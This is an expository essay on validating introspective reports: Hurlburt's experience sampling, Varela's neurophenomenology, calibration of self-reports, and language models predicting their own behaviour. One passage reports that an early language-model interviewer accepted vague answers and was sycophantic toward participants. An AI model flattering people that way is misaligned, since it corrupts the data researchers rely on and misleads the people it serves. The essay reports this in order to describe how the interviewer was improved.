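When someone says "I was talking to myself", the interviewer also asks whether it was happening at the moment of the beep, whether the person was speaking or listening, and what the words were. Someone who really was talking to themselves should be able to answer at least some of these questions, while someone who only assumes they were may not. But a detailed answer doesn't prove that the report is true, because people can invent details. People in Johansson and colleagues' choice-blindness experiment gave detailed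 reasons for choices they had never made, and a participant who wants to be helpful could presumably make up the words of an inner voice too.

### What sampling and questionnaires find

Hurlburt lists five common phenomena. *Inner speaking* is talking silently to oneself. *Inner seeing*, usually called having a mental image, is seeing something that is not there. *Feelings* are emotions the person is experiencing at that moment. *Sensory awareness* is attention to a sensation for its own sake, such as noticing the glint of a door handle while reaching for it. *Unsymbolized thinking* is thinking a definite thought without words or images. For example, a person may wonder whether there is enough petrol for the drive to Baltimore without the word "petrol" or a picture of the car coming to mind.

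Each of the five occurs in roughly a quarter of samples, and several can occur at once. For any one of them, some people almost never have it and others almost always do. Chance alone would not produce such differences. Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt took ten samples from each of 30 students, and nine students had no sensory awareness in any sample. If every student had it a quarter of the time, each would have about a 6% chance (0.75 to the tenth power) of showing none in ten samples, so we would expect only about two such students.

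Other methods give much higher figures for inner speech than DES. According to the review *Inner Speech*, students in an early beeper study, who filled in a short questionnaire at each beep, reported an interior monologue in about three quarters of samples. In DES studies, the figure for inner speaking is 20 to 25%. *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* (Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues, 2021) compared questionnaires with DES in three studies, and the questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high. In *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand* (Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues, 2016), a brain-scanner study, five people estimated beforehand that they spent an average of 72% of their time in inner speech. When the researchers sampled the same people in daily life, they found it at 18% of beeps.

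Hurlburt concludes that the questionnaires measure people's beliefs about their experience. That is plausible, since many people believe they talk to themselves constantly. But both figures rest on self-report, and there is no independent count of inner speech to check them against. DES could also underestimate inner speech. If interviewers ask for the exact words whenever participants mention an inner voice, participants may become reluctant to mention one. Faint inner speech may also fade before they write their notes. The two methods may also be counting different things, because DES separates inner speaking from inner hearing and wordless thought, while questionnaire respondents might count all three as an inner monologue.

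In *Multimethod Investigation of Pristine Inner Experience*, Lapping-Carr (2019) found that DES participants reported lower frequencies than people who answered either daily questionnaires or a questionnaire at each beep. Because the last group also reported on single moments, poor memory for long periods cannot explain the whole gap. Much of it probably comes from the DES interviews and training, which may remove errors or add them. Lapping-Carr takes the gap as evidence that questionnaires are invalid, but this assumes that the interviews remove errors.

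### Looking for evidence outside the report

Researchers can test DES by checking whether interviewers agree. In one study, two researchers independently interviewed the same participants about their samples and coded what they heard, and their codes matched well. This shows that the results depended little on which of them did the interview. It can't show that the participants were right, because a participant could make the same mistake in both interviews, and the interviewers shared a method and a set of categories.

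Krumm and Hurlburt tried to rule out selective reporting. A blog post by a man astonished to learn that some people have no internal monologue spread widely online in early 2020. Lena, a student at Hurlburt's university, read it and was sure that she had a constant monologue. Krumm and Hurlburt announced that they would sample her experience and report the result whatever it was. They posted uncut videos of the interviews as the study went on, with transcripts and their own comments. They call this an analogue of pre-registration, in which scientists publish their plans before they collect data.

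On the first day Lena reported a narrating monologue in both of the samples they discussed, but could not recall any of its words. She reported no such monologue in any of the 37 samples they discussed over the next ten sampling days. In seven of these (19%) she was inwardly speaking or hearing words, always in step with something she was reading or typing. In 20 (54%) she was inwardly seeing something, which surprised her because she had not thought of herself as a visual person. Once, while reading a textbook passage about how sleep patterns change with age, she saw a white-haired man watering his garden in early-morning light.

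Krumm and Hurlburt consider three explanations for the change after the first day. The first is that Lena's experience really changed, but they think this unlikely, and it would still mean that her monologue was not constant. The second is that they discouraged her from reporting a monologue, but they say they showed interest in it and asked for details. The third, which they accept, is that Lena discovered she had been wrong. Anyone can check the videos to see whether they pressed her. Lena used her own definition of "monologue" throughout, so a difference in wording can't explain the result. But interviewers can discourage a report without meaning to. Hurlburt was already known for the view that people overestimate their inner speech, and the first time Lena tried the method, she failed to answer questions about hers. Because the researchers published everything, they couldn't hide an unwelcome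 result, but they still had no record of what had been in Lena's mind.

Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues compared DES reports with brain scans. They recruited seven people in Berlin, five of whom completed the study. In the first session, participants lay in a scanner and silently said words on command, such as "elephant". They then had at least four days of DES training in daily life, followed by nine 25-minute scans with no task. They heard four beeps per scan, which gave 36 samples each and 180 in all. The interviewers, who did not know what the scanner had recorded, identified inner speaking in 52 of the samples (29%).

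The researchers examined two brain regions, the left inferior frontal gyrus, which is associated with producing speech, and Heschl's gyrus, which contains the primary auditory cortex. When participants spoke inwardly on command, activity rose in the frontal region and fell in Heschl's gyrus. When they spoke inwardly spontaneously, activity rose in Heschl's gyrus, and the researchers detected no change in the frontal region. The reversal in Heschl's gyrus appeared in all five participants. It also held when the researchers compared only the 20 samples in which three raters agreed that inner speaking was the main feature with the 85 in which they agreed that there was none.

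This is probably the best evidence that DES reports are not just made up. Neither the participants nor the interviewers could see the brain activity, yet it differed between the moments they classified as inner speaking and those they classified as free of it. So the reports seem to carry some information about brain activity, though participants may still have described their experience wrongly. Nobody had an established brain signature of spontaneous inner speech to compare the results with. The rise in auditory cortex activity was also surprising because, as Hurlburt and colleagues point out, people experience inner speaking as speaking, not as hearing. They suggest that the region may do more to represent speech than researchers usually assume. A sceptic could suggest instead that participants were hearing a voice and calling it speaking, and the data do not clearly rule that out. The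 commands also asked for single words, while spontaneous inner speech often comes in sentences, although the researchers doubt that this explains the difference.

Behaviour can also provide a check. In his review of the 2007 book, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini describes Hurlburt's work with a participant called Fran, whose samples suggested that she could have several mental images and several conscious processes at once. Hurlburt derived predictions from this and confirmed them. When he showed her pictures like the one that most people see either as a vase or as two faces, she said that she saw both at the same time. He also learned, after forming his hypothesis, that she would watch three televisions at once and could count money while holding an unrelated conversation. Her answer about the pictures was another self-report, but other people could watch her count money. According to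 Piccinini, even Schwitzgebel seems to accept that this case supports her reports. However, it supports an unusual claim about one person, and most reports do not lead to such distinctive predictions.

### Melanie, the proponent and the sceptic

Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel did no such tests with Melanie. They interviewed her about six days of samples and argued over how much to believe, drawing on her other reports, Hurlburt's experience with other participants and findings from psychology experiments. Hurlburt was inclined to accept most of what she said and Schwitzgebel to question it, though both made exceptions.

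Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel disagreed about what to make of Melanie's mistakes. Describing the first beep, she said that the voice was her "inner thought" voice and that she heard it whenever she was thinking. Her later samples did not bear this out. Hurlburt ignored the generalisation because, in his experience, people's general claims about themselves are often false, and making one does not stop a person from learning to describe single moments. Schwitzgebel wondered whether she had reported a distinctive voice at the beep *because* she believed that she always had one. Her confidence and the amount of detail she gave did not settle this for him.

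They also differed over the speed of the voice. Melanie said that it had taken less time than the same sentence would take aloud, although it had not felt rushed. Hurlburt found her description encouraging because she corrected herself, drew fine distinctions and admitted when she didn't know. He added that participants fairly often report fast inner speech that seems to them to run at normal speed. Schwitzgebel was more worried. He had reported inner speech at an ordinary pace when he sampled his own experience, and he now wondered whether most people's inner speech might be compressed, with only a few noticing. He tried producing inner speech while walking across campus, but became unsure whether he was saying each sentence once or twice. Hurlburt replied that this was a good reason to distrust deliberate self-observation and to use a beeper.

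Melanie also reported a rosy yellow glow in her head that went with finding the situation funny. Schwitzgebel asked whether it lay inside or outside the range of directions in which a person can normally see. Hurlburt objected that facts about eyesight need not apply to inner experience, and asked more openly whether she was looking forward, up, down or backwards at the glow. Melanie answered that she could see it in every direction at once, similar to being in a planetarium. Hurlburt thought that Schwitzgebel's question had not influenced her much. But she gave this description only after both men had asked about directions, and it is hard to tell whether she was remembering the experience or working out an answer.

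Schwitzgebel's other main worry was about memory. Up to 24 hours pass between a beep and its interview, and he suggested that participants may forget most of the experience and invent details to fill the gaps. Piccinini replies that Ericsson and Simon found that reports given after a task generally agree with reports given during it, though they contain less detail. He admits that this only weakens the objection. Most of that work concerned people solving set problems, and Schwitzgebel's worry was about the details. Krumm and Hurlburt say, without giving figures, that they have sometimes followed participants around and interviewed them right after the beep, and that this did not seem to make much difference.

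Piccinini thinks Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel end up closer than their book's subtitle, *Proponent Meets Skeptic*, suggests. Both consider DES worth pursuing and want its results tested by other means. He adds that such tests would make it a science. In his view, researchers should treat a report as public data, like an instrument reading, and find out under what conditions it is accurate, rather than treat it as a private observation that they must either trust or reject. Hurlburt wants to do this one person at a time, asking whether Melanie's or Fran's reports are faithful rather than whether DES as a whole is.

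### Does the training improve reports or shape them?

Participants' descriptions usually become clearer and more consistent over the days of sampling. Hurlburt takes this as a sign that they are getting better at observing, but their descriptions would change in the same way if they were gradually learning what their interviewers wanted to hear. This is the most important objection to DES, because the method depends on training.

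Hurlburt replied in 2026 that he adapts the training to each participant. He gives no standard instructions at the start, because telling everyone how to recognise inner speaking would suggest that they ought to have some. He teaches the difference between inner speaking and inner hearing only to people whose own samples raise the question. *Inner experience in the scanner* describes the same rule, under which the interviewer does not set out to ask about inner speech or images but explores them if the participant describes something of the kind. Hurlburt also warns his colleagues against forcing samples into the five categories.

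These precautions should reduce the interviewers' influence, but interviewers still decide which remarks to follow up and when an answer is clear enough. Krumm and Hurlburt report that their participant Lena used the word "sense" or "sensing" 69 times in the first nine sampling days before they began to think, on the tenth, that they knew what she meant. They concluded that her experience often had two "centers of gravity". In one sample, she was thinking about how injury can take away consciousness while also sharing the despair of someone to whom this had happened. From the first standpoint, she was aware of sharing that despair. Krumm and Hurlburt accept that they and Lena may have talked each other into a misunderstanding, and that every extra interview gives the interviewers another chance to influence the participant. A real test of this influence would be to have interviewers with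 opposite expectations about inner speech train similar groups of people, and see whether the groups' reports come to differ.

Such a test would need more skilled interviewers than there are. Hurlburt writes that he has not managed to train others to the standard he considers effective and doesn't fully know why. If only a few people can use a method properly, and its inventor decides who they are, outsiders will find it hard to check his results.

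### Disturbance, small samples and fidelity

A beep that makes people attend to their experience may also change that experience. McKelvie (2018), in *Can Inner Experience Be Apprehended in High Fidelity?*, points out that what participants report is no longer the natural, undisturbed experience that DES is meant to describe. Hurlburt agrees that any attempt to observe an experience disturbs it, and says the question is how much. He compares the investigator to a naturalist who parachutes into a forest and scares off some animals, but can still learn a lot about what lives there. The comparison is fair, except that a naturalist could use hidden cameras to find out which animals she had scared off, and there is no equivalent way to observe experience without disturbing it.

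The setting can make a difference. In the scanner study, inner seeing occurred in 35% of the scanner samples, but two of the five participants had none in their daily-life samples. Across the five, the frequency of inner seeing in the scanner was unrelated to its frequency in daily life. The researchers concluded that the inner seeing was probably a product of lying in the scanner, and studied inner speaking instead, which was more consistent between the settings.

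DES studies are also small. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (Carmon, Bersch and colleagues, 2026) reports that they rarely have more than ten participants, because each one takes many hours of an expert's time. Hurlburt and colleagues defend the small samples by pointing out that a study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, depends on the noise in the data as well as the number of participants. If training gets everybody to mean the same thing by "inner speaking", a few people may be enough. This is a reasonable defence of the scanner study, which found an effect in every participant. It is a weaker defence of estimates of how common an experience is in the population, because a handful of volunteers can be unusual however well they describe their experience. If we accept Lena's later reports, a single case like hers can show that a confident person may be wrong about herself,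 but it can't show how common such mistakes are.

Carmon and colleagues, who include Hurlburt, have built a language model that interviews human participants about their beeps, which could make larger studies possible. They first told a model to read Hurlburt's transcripts and imitate him, but it strayed from the moment of the beep, accepted vague answers and was sycophantic. The current version must follow explicit steps. It rates each answer on up to eleven qualities, such as whether the participant has separated the moment of the beep from later reflection, and keeps a list of what is confirmed, uncertain or ruled out. It also follows the rule that "fluency is not access", so it gives little weight to a confident general statement until the participant adds concrete detail. The team has not yet validated it against expert interviewers. Even if it matches them, that would allow larger studies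 without showing that the experts' own interviews produce accurate descriptions.

The psychologist Henry Schlinger made a more basic objection to Hurlburt's claim that some people rarely or never talk to themselves. He suggested that such people might be talking to themselves without being aware of it, or might never have learned to label it. *Response*, a published reply, takes this as a claim about experience, not unconscious processes. If people produce inner speech without experiencing it, DES is not wrong about them, because it describes only what they experience. If they experience it but lack the word for it, several days of careful questions should reveal it, though they might not.

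All these objections would matter less if someone could check the reports directly. Hurlburt concedes that nobody has established the fidelity of DES, or of any other method for studying inner experience. He says the best he can do is find people who seem to want to describe their experience faithfully, teach them a careful method, and remove from their accounts anything that could not be a description. Any one participant might still be lying, but he expects the truth to emerge over many people.

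Pooling reports from many participants would work if their errors were independent, because errors in different directions tend to cancel out. But Nisbett and Wilson's experiments showed that a whole group can make the same mistake when everyone relies on the same common beliefs. In DES's favor, its participants often end up contradicting the common belief that everyone talks to themselves all the time, so they can't be getting that result from folk psychology. They could be getting it from the interviewers, however, and pooling more participants would not remove an error the interviewers introduced.

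### What DES does not try to report

Hurlburt limits DES to what a person directly experiences at a given moment. A participant may report picturing a woman's face, but if he adds that he pictured her because she had hurt his feelings, the interviewers leave out the reason. Here Hurlburt follows Skinner, who objected to explaining behaviour by inner states that nobody observes. If we say that John eats because he is hungry, we assume that a state called hunger exists and causes the eating. Hurlburt thinks introspection cannot overcome this objection, so DES participants learn to stop saying "because". He also rules out explanations that cite traits, such as "He talks a lot because he is extroverted".

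So even if DES is as accurate as Hurlburt hopes, it does not answer the doubts that Nisbett and Wilson raised about people's explanations of their own behaviour. It does not provide reports of goals either. DES can record that a person was wondering at the beep how to get a promotion, but whether the person has a lasting aim that guides what they do depends on many moments and on their behaviour. Hurlburt himself distinguishes having an emotion from experiencing it. In his example, a participant knows on reflection that she was angry with her husband at the beep, although she was not directly experiencing any anger. Similarly, a goal could guide someone's behaviour all day without appearing in a single sample, so its absence would not show that the person lacked it.

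## Neurophenomenology and the dispute over it

In the Berlin scanner study, Hurlburt and colleagues recorded brain activity to see whether it would support what trained participants said about their inner speech. In 1996, the neuroscientist Francisco Varela had proposed combining the two kinds of data more closely, in a programme he called *neurophenomenology*. Researchers would train people to describe their experience, use the descriptions to interpret brain recordings, and then use the recordings to question and refine the descriptions. If it worked, this would ease the ground truth problem, because researchers could start without a perfect record of a person's experience. But it is not obvious that two uncertain sources can correct each other.

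### Varela's proposal

Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live through it, early in the twentieth century. In *Neurophenomenology* (1996), Varela adopted Husserl's practice of bracketing, which Hurlburt's interviewers also use. Varela describes four parts to the skill. First, people suspend their habitual beliefs about an experience and turn their attention from what they are experiencing to how they are experiencing it. Second, they imagine how the experience might have been different until some feature of it becomes evident. Third, they put that feature into words or drawings so that others can compare it with their own experience. Fourth, they practise, because the attitude is hard to hold.

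Varela thought that bracketing would prevent the problems of the early psychology laboratories. Researchers there told observers what to look for and which distinctions to make, so the reports drifted towards each laboratory's theory and the disputes became "arguments about authority". Varela's standard of evidence is open to question, though. He counts a feature of experience as established when it is evident to the person examining it, and compares this to finding a mathematical proof convincing. But other mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and people in the choice-blindness experiments sounded just as confident when their reasons were false. However, Varela also requires people to compare their descriptions with one another and with findings about the brain.

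His working hypothesis was that descriptions of experience and findings in cognitive science "relate to each other through reciprocal constraints", which later writers usually call *mutual constraint*. Suppose a participant does the same task a hundred times. The brain recordings alone may give researchers no reason to separate the trials on which he was alert from those on which he was daydreaming, but his reports do. If the recordings from his "alert" trials then fall into two distinct groups, the researchers can ask him whether he has been using one word for two different conditions. He may notice a difference he had missed, or the split may have nothing to do with his experience.

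Varela argued that first-person accounts should help decide whether a theory about the brain is right, and should not be "merely coincidental or heuristic information". For example, a theory that synchronised brain activity underlies conscious experience should also account for how people describe the passing of time.

He offered the programme as a remedy for what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem, explaining how physical processes could give rise to experience at all. The method does not depend on solving that problem. Lutz and Thompson (2003), in another paper called *Neurophenomenology*, write that the programme does not try to solve it on Chalmers's terms.

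### The 2002 study of readiness

When researchers show someone the same image many times, the brain's response varies a great deal from one showing to the next. Researchers usually treat this variation as noise and average it out. In 2002 Antoine Lutz and his colleagues published a pilot study that tested whether some of the variation came from what participants were doing mentally when the image appeared.

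In each trial, the four participants looked for seven seconds at a pattern of dots with no depth cues. The pattern then changed slightly so that each eye received a different version, and participants who fused the two versions saw a three-dimensional shape. They pressed a button as soon as the shape had fully emerged and immediately gave a short verbal report. Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, recorded their brains' electrical activity throughout.

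Before the recordings, the participants trained intensively on the task, describing their experience aloud after each trial. The researchers told them to attend to their mental processes and to how it felt when the shape emerged. Some already knew how to bracket. The experimenter asked the others open questions much like those of the elicitation interview, such as "What did you feel before and after the image appeared?" One participant answered that the image had seemed to appear at the edge of attention, and that the shape had then suddenly swallowed that attention up. In these conversations, participants settled on their own stable labels for what they experienced.

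The labels had a common theme, which was how prepared the participant had felt, and the researchers used it to sort the trials into three main categories:

- *Steady readiness* covered most trials. Participants said they had been "ready" or "present" when the image came and had responded at once, usually with a feeling of continuity.
- *Fragmented readiness* covered trials on which they had tried to be ready but had been a little tired or distracted. The shape came as a small surprise.
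- *Unreadiness* covered trials on which the image interrupted them in the middle of a memory, plan or fantasy.

Two participants became unready without intending to. The other two deliberately distracted themselves by fantasising, making plans or picturing something, and the researchers analysed this deliberate distraction separately. One participant also described open attention without active preparation, which the researchers put in its own category.

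EEG signals rise and fall in cycles, at many speeds at once. As Hanslmayr (2007) explains, researchers use the size of the swings at one electrode to measure how synchronized the neurons in that area are. To measure synchrony between distant areas, they compare the point each signal has reached in its cycle, called its *phase*, at two electrodes. In one common method, they draw the gap between the two phases as an arrow on a clock face, repeat this for many trials or moments, and average the arrows. The average arrow has a length of 1 if the gap is always the same, and a length close to 0 if the gap varies at random, because the arrows cancel out. Two signals can count as synchronized even if they peak at different times, as long as the gap between them stays constant.

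Lutz and Thompson describe one participant's results in detail, comparing 154 trials of steady readiness with 38 of unreadiness. On the ready trials, a pattern of synchrony appeared early among the frontal electrodes and on average lasted throughout the trial, and he pressed the button after about 300 milliseconds. On the unready trials, no stable pattern appeared before the image. When the image came, synchrony between the front and back of the head largely broke down, a new frontal pattern formed slowly, and he took about 600 milliseconds to respond.

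In all four participants, fast activity between 30 and 70 cycles per second (the *gamma band*) grew stronger during the wait on prepared trials but not on unprepared ones. The patterns of synchrony varied widely between participants in location, speed and timing, but each participant's pattern stayed much the same over several days. In one participant, it recurred in three recordings, of 59, 60 and 35 trials.

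### What averaging hides

To see why the sorting matters, suppose a participant completes 100 trials, and researchers measure how far frontal synchrony rises or falls before the image appears, compared with an earlier baseline.

| Trials | Number | Frontal synchrony before the image | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as ready | 60 | +20% | 300 ms |
| Reported as unready | 40 | −30% | 600 ms |
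| All together | 100 | 0% | 420 ms |

Both kinds of trial show a change in the frontal region before the image appears, but in opposite directions. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would therefore conclude that there was no change. The average reaction time is equally misleading because it describes neither kind of trial.

If the researcher had sorted the trials by tossing a coin, both groups would have averaged close to zero. A reliable difference between them is therefore evidence that the labels carry information about the brain. The evidence would be the same if the participant had called the two kinds of trial "blue" and "green", so the sorting can succeed without assuming that "ready" is a true description.

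### From the brain back to the report

The 2002 study used reports to interpret brain data, but not the other way round. Lutz and Thompson wrote that brain data "might eventually constrain" reports, and cited research on epilepsy by Michel Le Van Quyen and Claire Petitmengin as a preliminary example. Suppose recordings show that a patient's brain activity changes some minutes before a seizure, during a period he remembers as ordinary. An interviewer can help him recall that period and ask him to describe it. He may remember a sensation he had overlooked, and learn to recognise it the next time.

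Researchers could then check his report by counting how often a seizure follows the sensation and how often the sensation comes without one. This would show whether the sensation is a useful warning, though not whether he describes it well. If the patient and the interviewer both know that something happened in the brain, they may also keep looking until they find an experience to match. To guard against this, the interviewer could ask about ordinary periods too, without knowing which periods were ordinary.

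### A formal model between report and brain

In a recent version of the programme, researchers use a mathematical model to connect participants' reports with brain recordings. Lutz, Abdoun and colleagues call this *deep computational neurophenomenology* in *An Overview of Neurophenomenological Approaches to Meditation*. It builds on theories in which the brain estimates the causes of its sensations by combining expectations with incoming signals, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. The researchers look for a model of this process that fits both the reports and the recordings.

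Suppose someone in a pain experiment expects a pain of 2 out of 10 and receives a signal of 8. If the two have equal weight, the estimate is 5. If the signal has three times the weight of the expectation, the estimate is (2 + 3 × 8) / 4 = 6.5. A *deep* model also estimates how reliable the signal is, so it includes estimates about its own processing as well as about the pain. Lutz, Abdoun and colleagues call this "parametric depth" and use it to model both what a person experiences and how. In the example, the report "the pain was strong" would correspond to the estimate, while "I was absorbed in the pain" might correspond to the weight on the signal. Experienced meditators are useful participants in this research because they practise noticing the quality of their attention.

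A model is useful because it turns a report into a prediction. If a meditator says she has become less absorbed in the pain, the weight on the signal should fall, and the model then implies a particular change in the brain recordings. If that change does not occur, the report or the model is wrong. But researchers also have to decide which words correspond to which quantity, and after a failed prediction they could revise that decision instead of doubting the report. A model with many adjustable quantities can fit almost any combination of words and recordings. The approach would be more convincing if researchers set the model's quantities using some sessions, then predicted the brain data in other sessions better than they could with a simpler model. Lutz, Abdoun and colleagues say only that the approach "could contribute" to understanding consciousness.

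### How much the correlation supports

The 2002 results show that participants' reports carried information about their brains, but not that the participants described their experience correctly. For example, one participant reported an impression of fusion between himself and the shape on ready trials, and his EEG cannot be used to check whether "fusion" was the right word.

Lutz and Thompson point to a resemblance between the break this participant felt in the flow of his experience on unready trials and the break in his brain's synchrony on those trials. But an abrupt change in the brain need not feel abrupt. Varela himself had criticised treating a brain event as the explanation of an experience because it "looks like" the experience.

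The timing of the reports raises another problem, because participants gave them after pressing the button, when they already knew whether the shape had come quickly or taken them by surprise. Someone who noticed that he had been slow could have concluded that he hadn't been ready, without remembering anything about the wait. His report would still correlate with his brain activity during the wait, as long as that activity affected how fast he saw the shape. In that case an observer with a stopwatch might have labelled the trials nearly as well as he did, and the reports would show no privileged access. Researchers could test this in two ways that Lutz and Thompson don't describe. They could check whether the labels still predict the earlier brain activity among trials with equal reaction times. They could also stop some trials before the image appears and ask for a report then, much as Hurlburt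 does with his beeper.

They do answer the worry that Nisbett and Wilson had already discredited such reports. They argue that the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments were wrong about the *causes* of their states, and that a proper phenomenological description leaves causes out. Hurlburt sets the same limit for DES. But the limit is hard to follow. On unready trials, Lutz's participants said they had seen the shape only because their eyes were in the right position, which is a claim about a cause.

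The philosopher Daniel Dennett had recommended a more neutral attitude in 1991. In his method, *heterophenomenology*, researchers collect people's reports from a third-person standpoint, without assuming the reports are true. Lutz and Thompson accept his warnings about bias and deny that trained participants are infallible. They object that if Dennett rejects first-person training, his method can't produce refined reports, and that if he accepts it, his method is just phenomenology under another name. The second conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because a researcher could train participants as thoroughly as Lutz did and still treat "ready" as a label whose meaning is still unknown, and all the findings of the 2002 study would still hold.

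### Choosing the categories and the brain measure

Critics may also suspect that the researchers chose categories to suit the brain data. This is less likely because participants developed their labels during training and applied them right after each trial, before anyone had analysed the recordings. However, the researchers did choose to group the trials by readiness and set aside finer categories that some participants had also found, such as how the shape unfolded.

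The researchers had more freedom in analyzing the EEG. A cap with 30 electrodes gives 435 pairs, and each pair can be examined at many frequencies and moments. Even if ready and unready trials did not differ, about 22 of the 435 pairs would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance. Statistical corrections can deal with this, but the freedom grows if each participant may have a different pattern.

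The best reply is that the patterns recurred on different days, which chance findings should not do. Still, the published example compares ready trials only with other ready trials. Each person's EEG patterns are fairly distinctive anyway, so the evidence would be stronger if the *difference* between ready and unready trials also recurred. This problem does not apply to the rise in gamma activity, because it appeared in all four participants and only on prepared trials.

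The meaning of the EEG patterns is also uncertain. Lutz and Thompson call large-scale synchrony the "best current candidate" for the brain basis of consciousness, and cite findings that it changes with arousal, attention, perception and memory. So a rise in synchrony can't confirm that a participant was ready rather than, say, wide awake. Gamma activity is also hard to interpret because muscles in the scalp and face produce electrical signals in the same band, and people may tense these muscles while bracing for an image. Researchers who compare a language model's reports with its activations similarly have to establish what the activations mean.

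### Training that changes the experience

Someone who has spent hours examining how a shape emerges from dots may no longer see it as other people do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar objection in 1993 to an earlier book that Varela co-wrote, arguing that learning to observe experience interferes with everyday experience. Varela replied that no one has a privileged standpoint from which to say which experience is real. He held that experience is pliable and that training, like learning an instrument, brings out aspects of it that were not available before. Lutz and Thompson go further, calling the change "not a limitation, but an advantage". In their view, a wine taster has gained a more discriminating experience and, with it, the ability to describe what he tastes.

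They are right that changing an experience is compatible with learning about it. But if training creates some of the features that people then describe, we might learn little about anyone else from their descriptions, even if those are accurate. Lutz and Thompson accept that it is an open question whether findings from trained participants generalise. The 2002 study had no untrained group, so it could not answer that question or show how much the training helped. People who have never practised phenomenology can often say whether they were paying attention, and sorting the trials by their answers might have worked almost as well.

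Varela's reply also makes it harder to say what would count as a mistaken report. If there is no fact about what the experience was like apart from the trained act of examining it, it may be hard to tell a person who has described the experience wrongly from one who has changed it.

The difficulty is greater when the training comes with a doctrine. Lutz and Thompson recommend working with experienced Buddhist meditators, whose traditions offer stable categories and detailed procedures. Coseru, in *From Phenomenology to First-person Phenomena and Back*, replies that people always report through concepts, language and culture. Meditators who report awareness without a division between subject and object may be describing what their tradition has taught them to expect, so agreement among them could come from shared experience or shared teaching. Coseru adds that developing reporting procedures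 that give reproducible results remains a challenge.

### Is it a distinct programme?

Bayne (2004), in *Closing the gap?*, asked what neurophenomenologists are trying to do, how, and whether they have a distinctive and unified programme. The 2002 study gives reason to ask these questions. Varela had said that first-person accounts should be more than a heuristic, yet Lutz and Thompson use that word for the role that reports played in finding the brain patterns. Psychologists had long asked participants whether they were paying attention. The study was new in having trained participants make the categories themselves, and in using those categories to explain variation that other researchers discard. The technique is useful but falls well short of mutual constraint, in which the brain data would also have led someone to revise a report.

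Bayne also thought it inconsistent for neurophenomenologists to treat experience as a domain of its own while wanting to explain the causal principles behind it. Lutz (2004) summarises this objection in *Introduction*, his opening essay for a journal issue on the subject. Lutz and Thompson reply that they want to bridge the gap between experience and brain by linking accounts of the two, without reducing one to the other. This dispute matters little for checking reports, because sorting trials by report works the same way whether or not experience is reducible to brain activity.

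### Calibrating without a trusted instrument

Calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with known values and correcting it where they differ. There are no known values for reports of experience. Checking the reports against brain activity requires knowing which brain activity goes with which experience, and researchers mostly learn that by asking people what they experienced.

The makers of the first thermometers faced a similar problem. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to know the true temperature at each step, which itself required a thermometer. They got around this by using fixed points, such as the temperature of melting ice, and by comparing thermometers that contained different fluids. The 2002 study also has something like a fixed point, because two participants distracted themselves on purpose. If the experimenter had chosen those trials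 at random and told the participants when to daydream, the study would have had an independent record of when they were supposed to be distracted.

Researchers can also check imperfect measures against one another. Suppose the participant's report, the reaction time and an EEG score each classify a trial as ready or unready, and nobody knows how accurate any of them is. Assume each measure is right more often than not, is equally accurate on ready and unready trials, and makes its mistakes independently of the other two. If a measure is right with probability *p*, let *a* = 2*p* − 1, so that *a* is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect measure. For any two measures, the share of trials on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their values of *a*.

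| Pair of measures | Agree | Disagree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report and reaction time | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| Report and EEG | 66% | 34% | 0.32 |
| Reaction time and EEG | 62% | 38% | 0.24 |

With these invented figures, multiplying the first two differences and dividing by the third gives the square of the report's *a*: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So *a* is 0.8, and the report is right on 90% of trials. The same method gives 80% for reaction time and 70% for the EEG. None of these calculations requires knowing whether the participant was ready on any trial.

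The result depends on the three measures having independent errors. If participants judge their readiness partly by how fast they responded, an unusual delay will distort both the report and the reaction time. The two will then agree too often, and the calculation will overstate the report's accuracy. The calculation also doesn't identify what the three measures have in common, which might be readiness, wakefulness, or whether the eyes were well aligned. To find out, researchers would have to vary one of these while holding the others constant, or measure it separately, for instance with an eye tracker.

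Interviews need similar checks. Froese, Gould and Barrett, in *Re-viewing from within*, observe that scientists sometimes use introspection and debriefing interviews to design their studies, but rarely describe or evaluate these methods in print. *Validating and calibrating first- and second-person methods in the science of consciousness* (2011), by Froese, Gould and Seth, suggested a "Double Blind Interview" as a way of evaluating DES, the elicitation interview and other methods, according to Hurlburt's reply, *Descriptive Experience Sampling, the Explicitation Interview, and Pristine Experience* (2011). In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patient nor the doctor knows who received the drug. An interviewer who does not know what a participant saw, or what the researchers expect, can't steer the participant towards it. Petitmengin's interviewer was not blind in this way, since he had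 swapped the photographs himself.

Blinding removes one source of shared error, but it would not remove errors that come from the method, such as pressing for detail until the participant supplies some. To detect those, researchers could give participants an experience with features set in advance, have blinded interviewers ask about it using different methods, and count the accurate and invented details reported under each method.

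## Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Nisbett and Wilson's participants knew little more about the causes of their behaviour than outsiders who had only read a description of the experiment. Researchers can run the same comparison on a language model. They ask the model to predict its own behaviour, ask an observer to predict it from the same public evidence, and score both predictions against what the model does. The observer can be another language model or a simple statistical classifier. These predictions are easier to check than people's, because researchers can ask the model the question in a fresh conversation, where it has no memory of its prediction.

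The relevant score is the *margin*, the model's accuracy minus the observer's. If a model correctly predicts whether it will choose the cautious option in 70 of 100 dilemmas, its margin is 70% minus the observer's accuracy.

| Observer | Observer's accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that always answers "cautious" | 60% | +10 |
| Another model that sees only the dilemmas | 64% | +6 |
| Another model that has also studied the first model's past choices | 70% | 0 |

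A score of 70% looks like self-knowledge only when compared with the simple rule. The last row shows that anyone with the record of past choices could have done as well. With only 100 dilemmas, a difference of less than about 13 points between two predictors could easily be chance, if their mistakes are unrelated.

### Models trained to predict themselves

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version of this test. Its definition of introspection is stricter than the one used so far. Under this definition, a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not.

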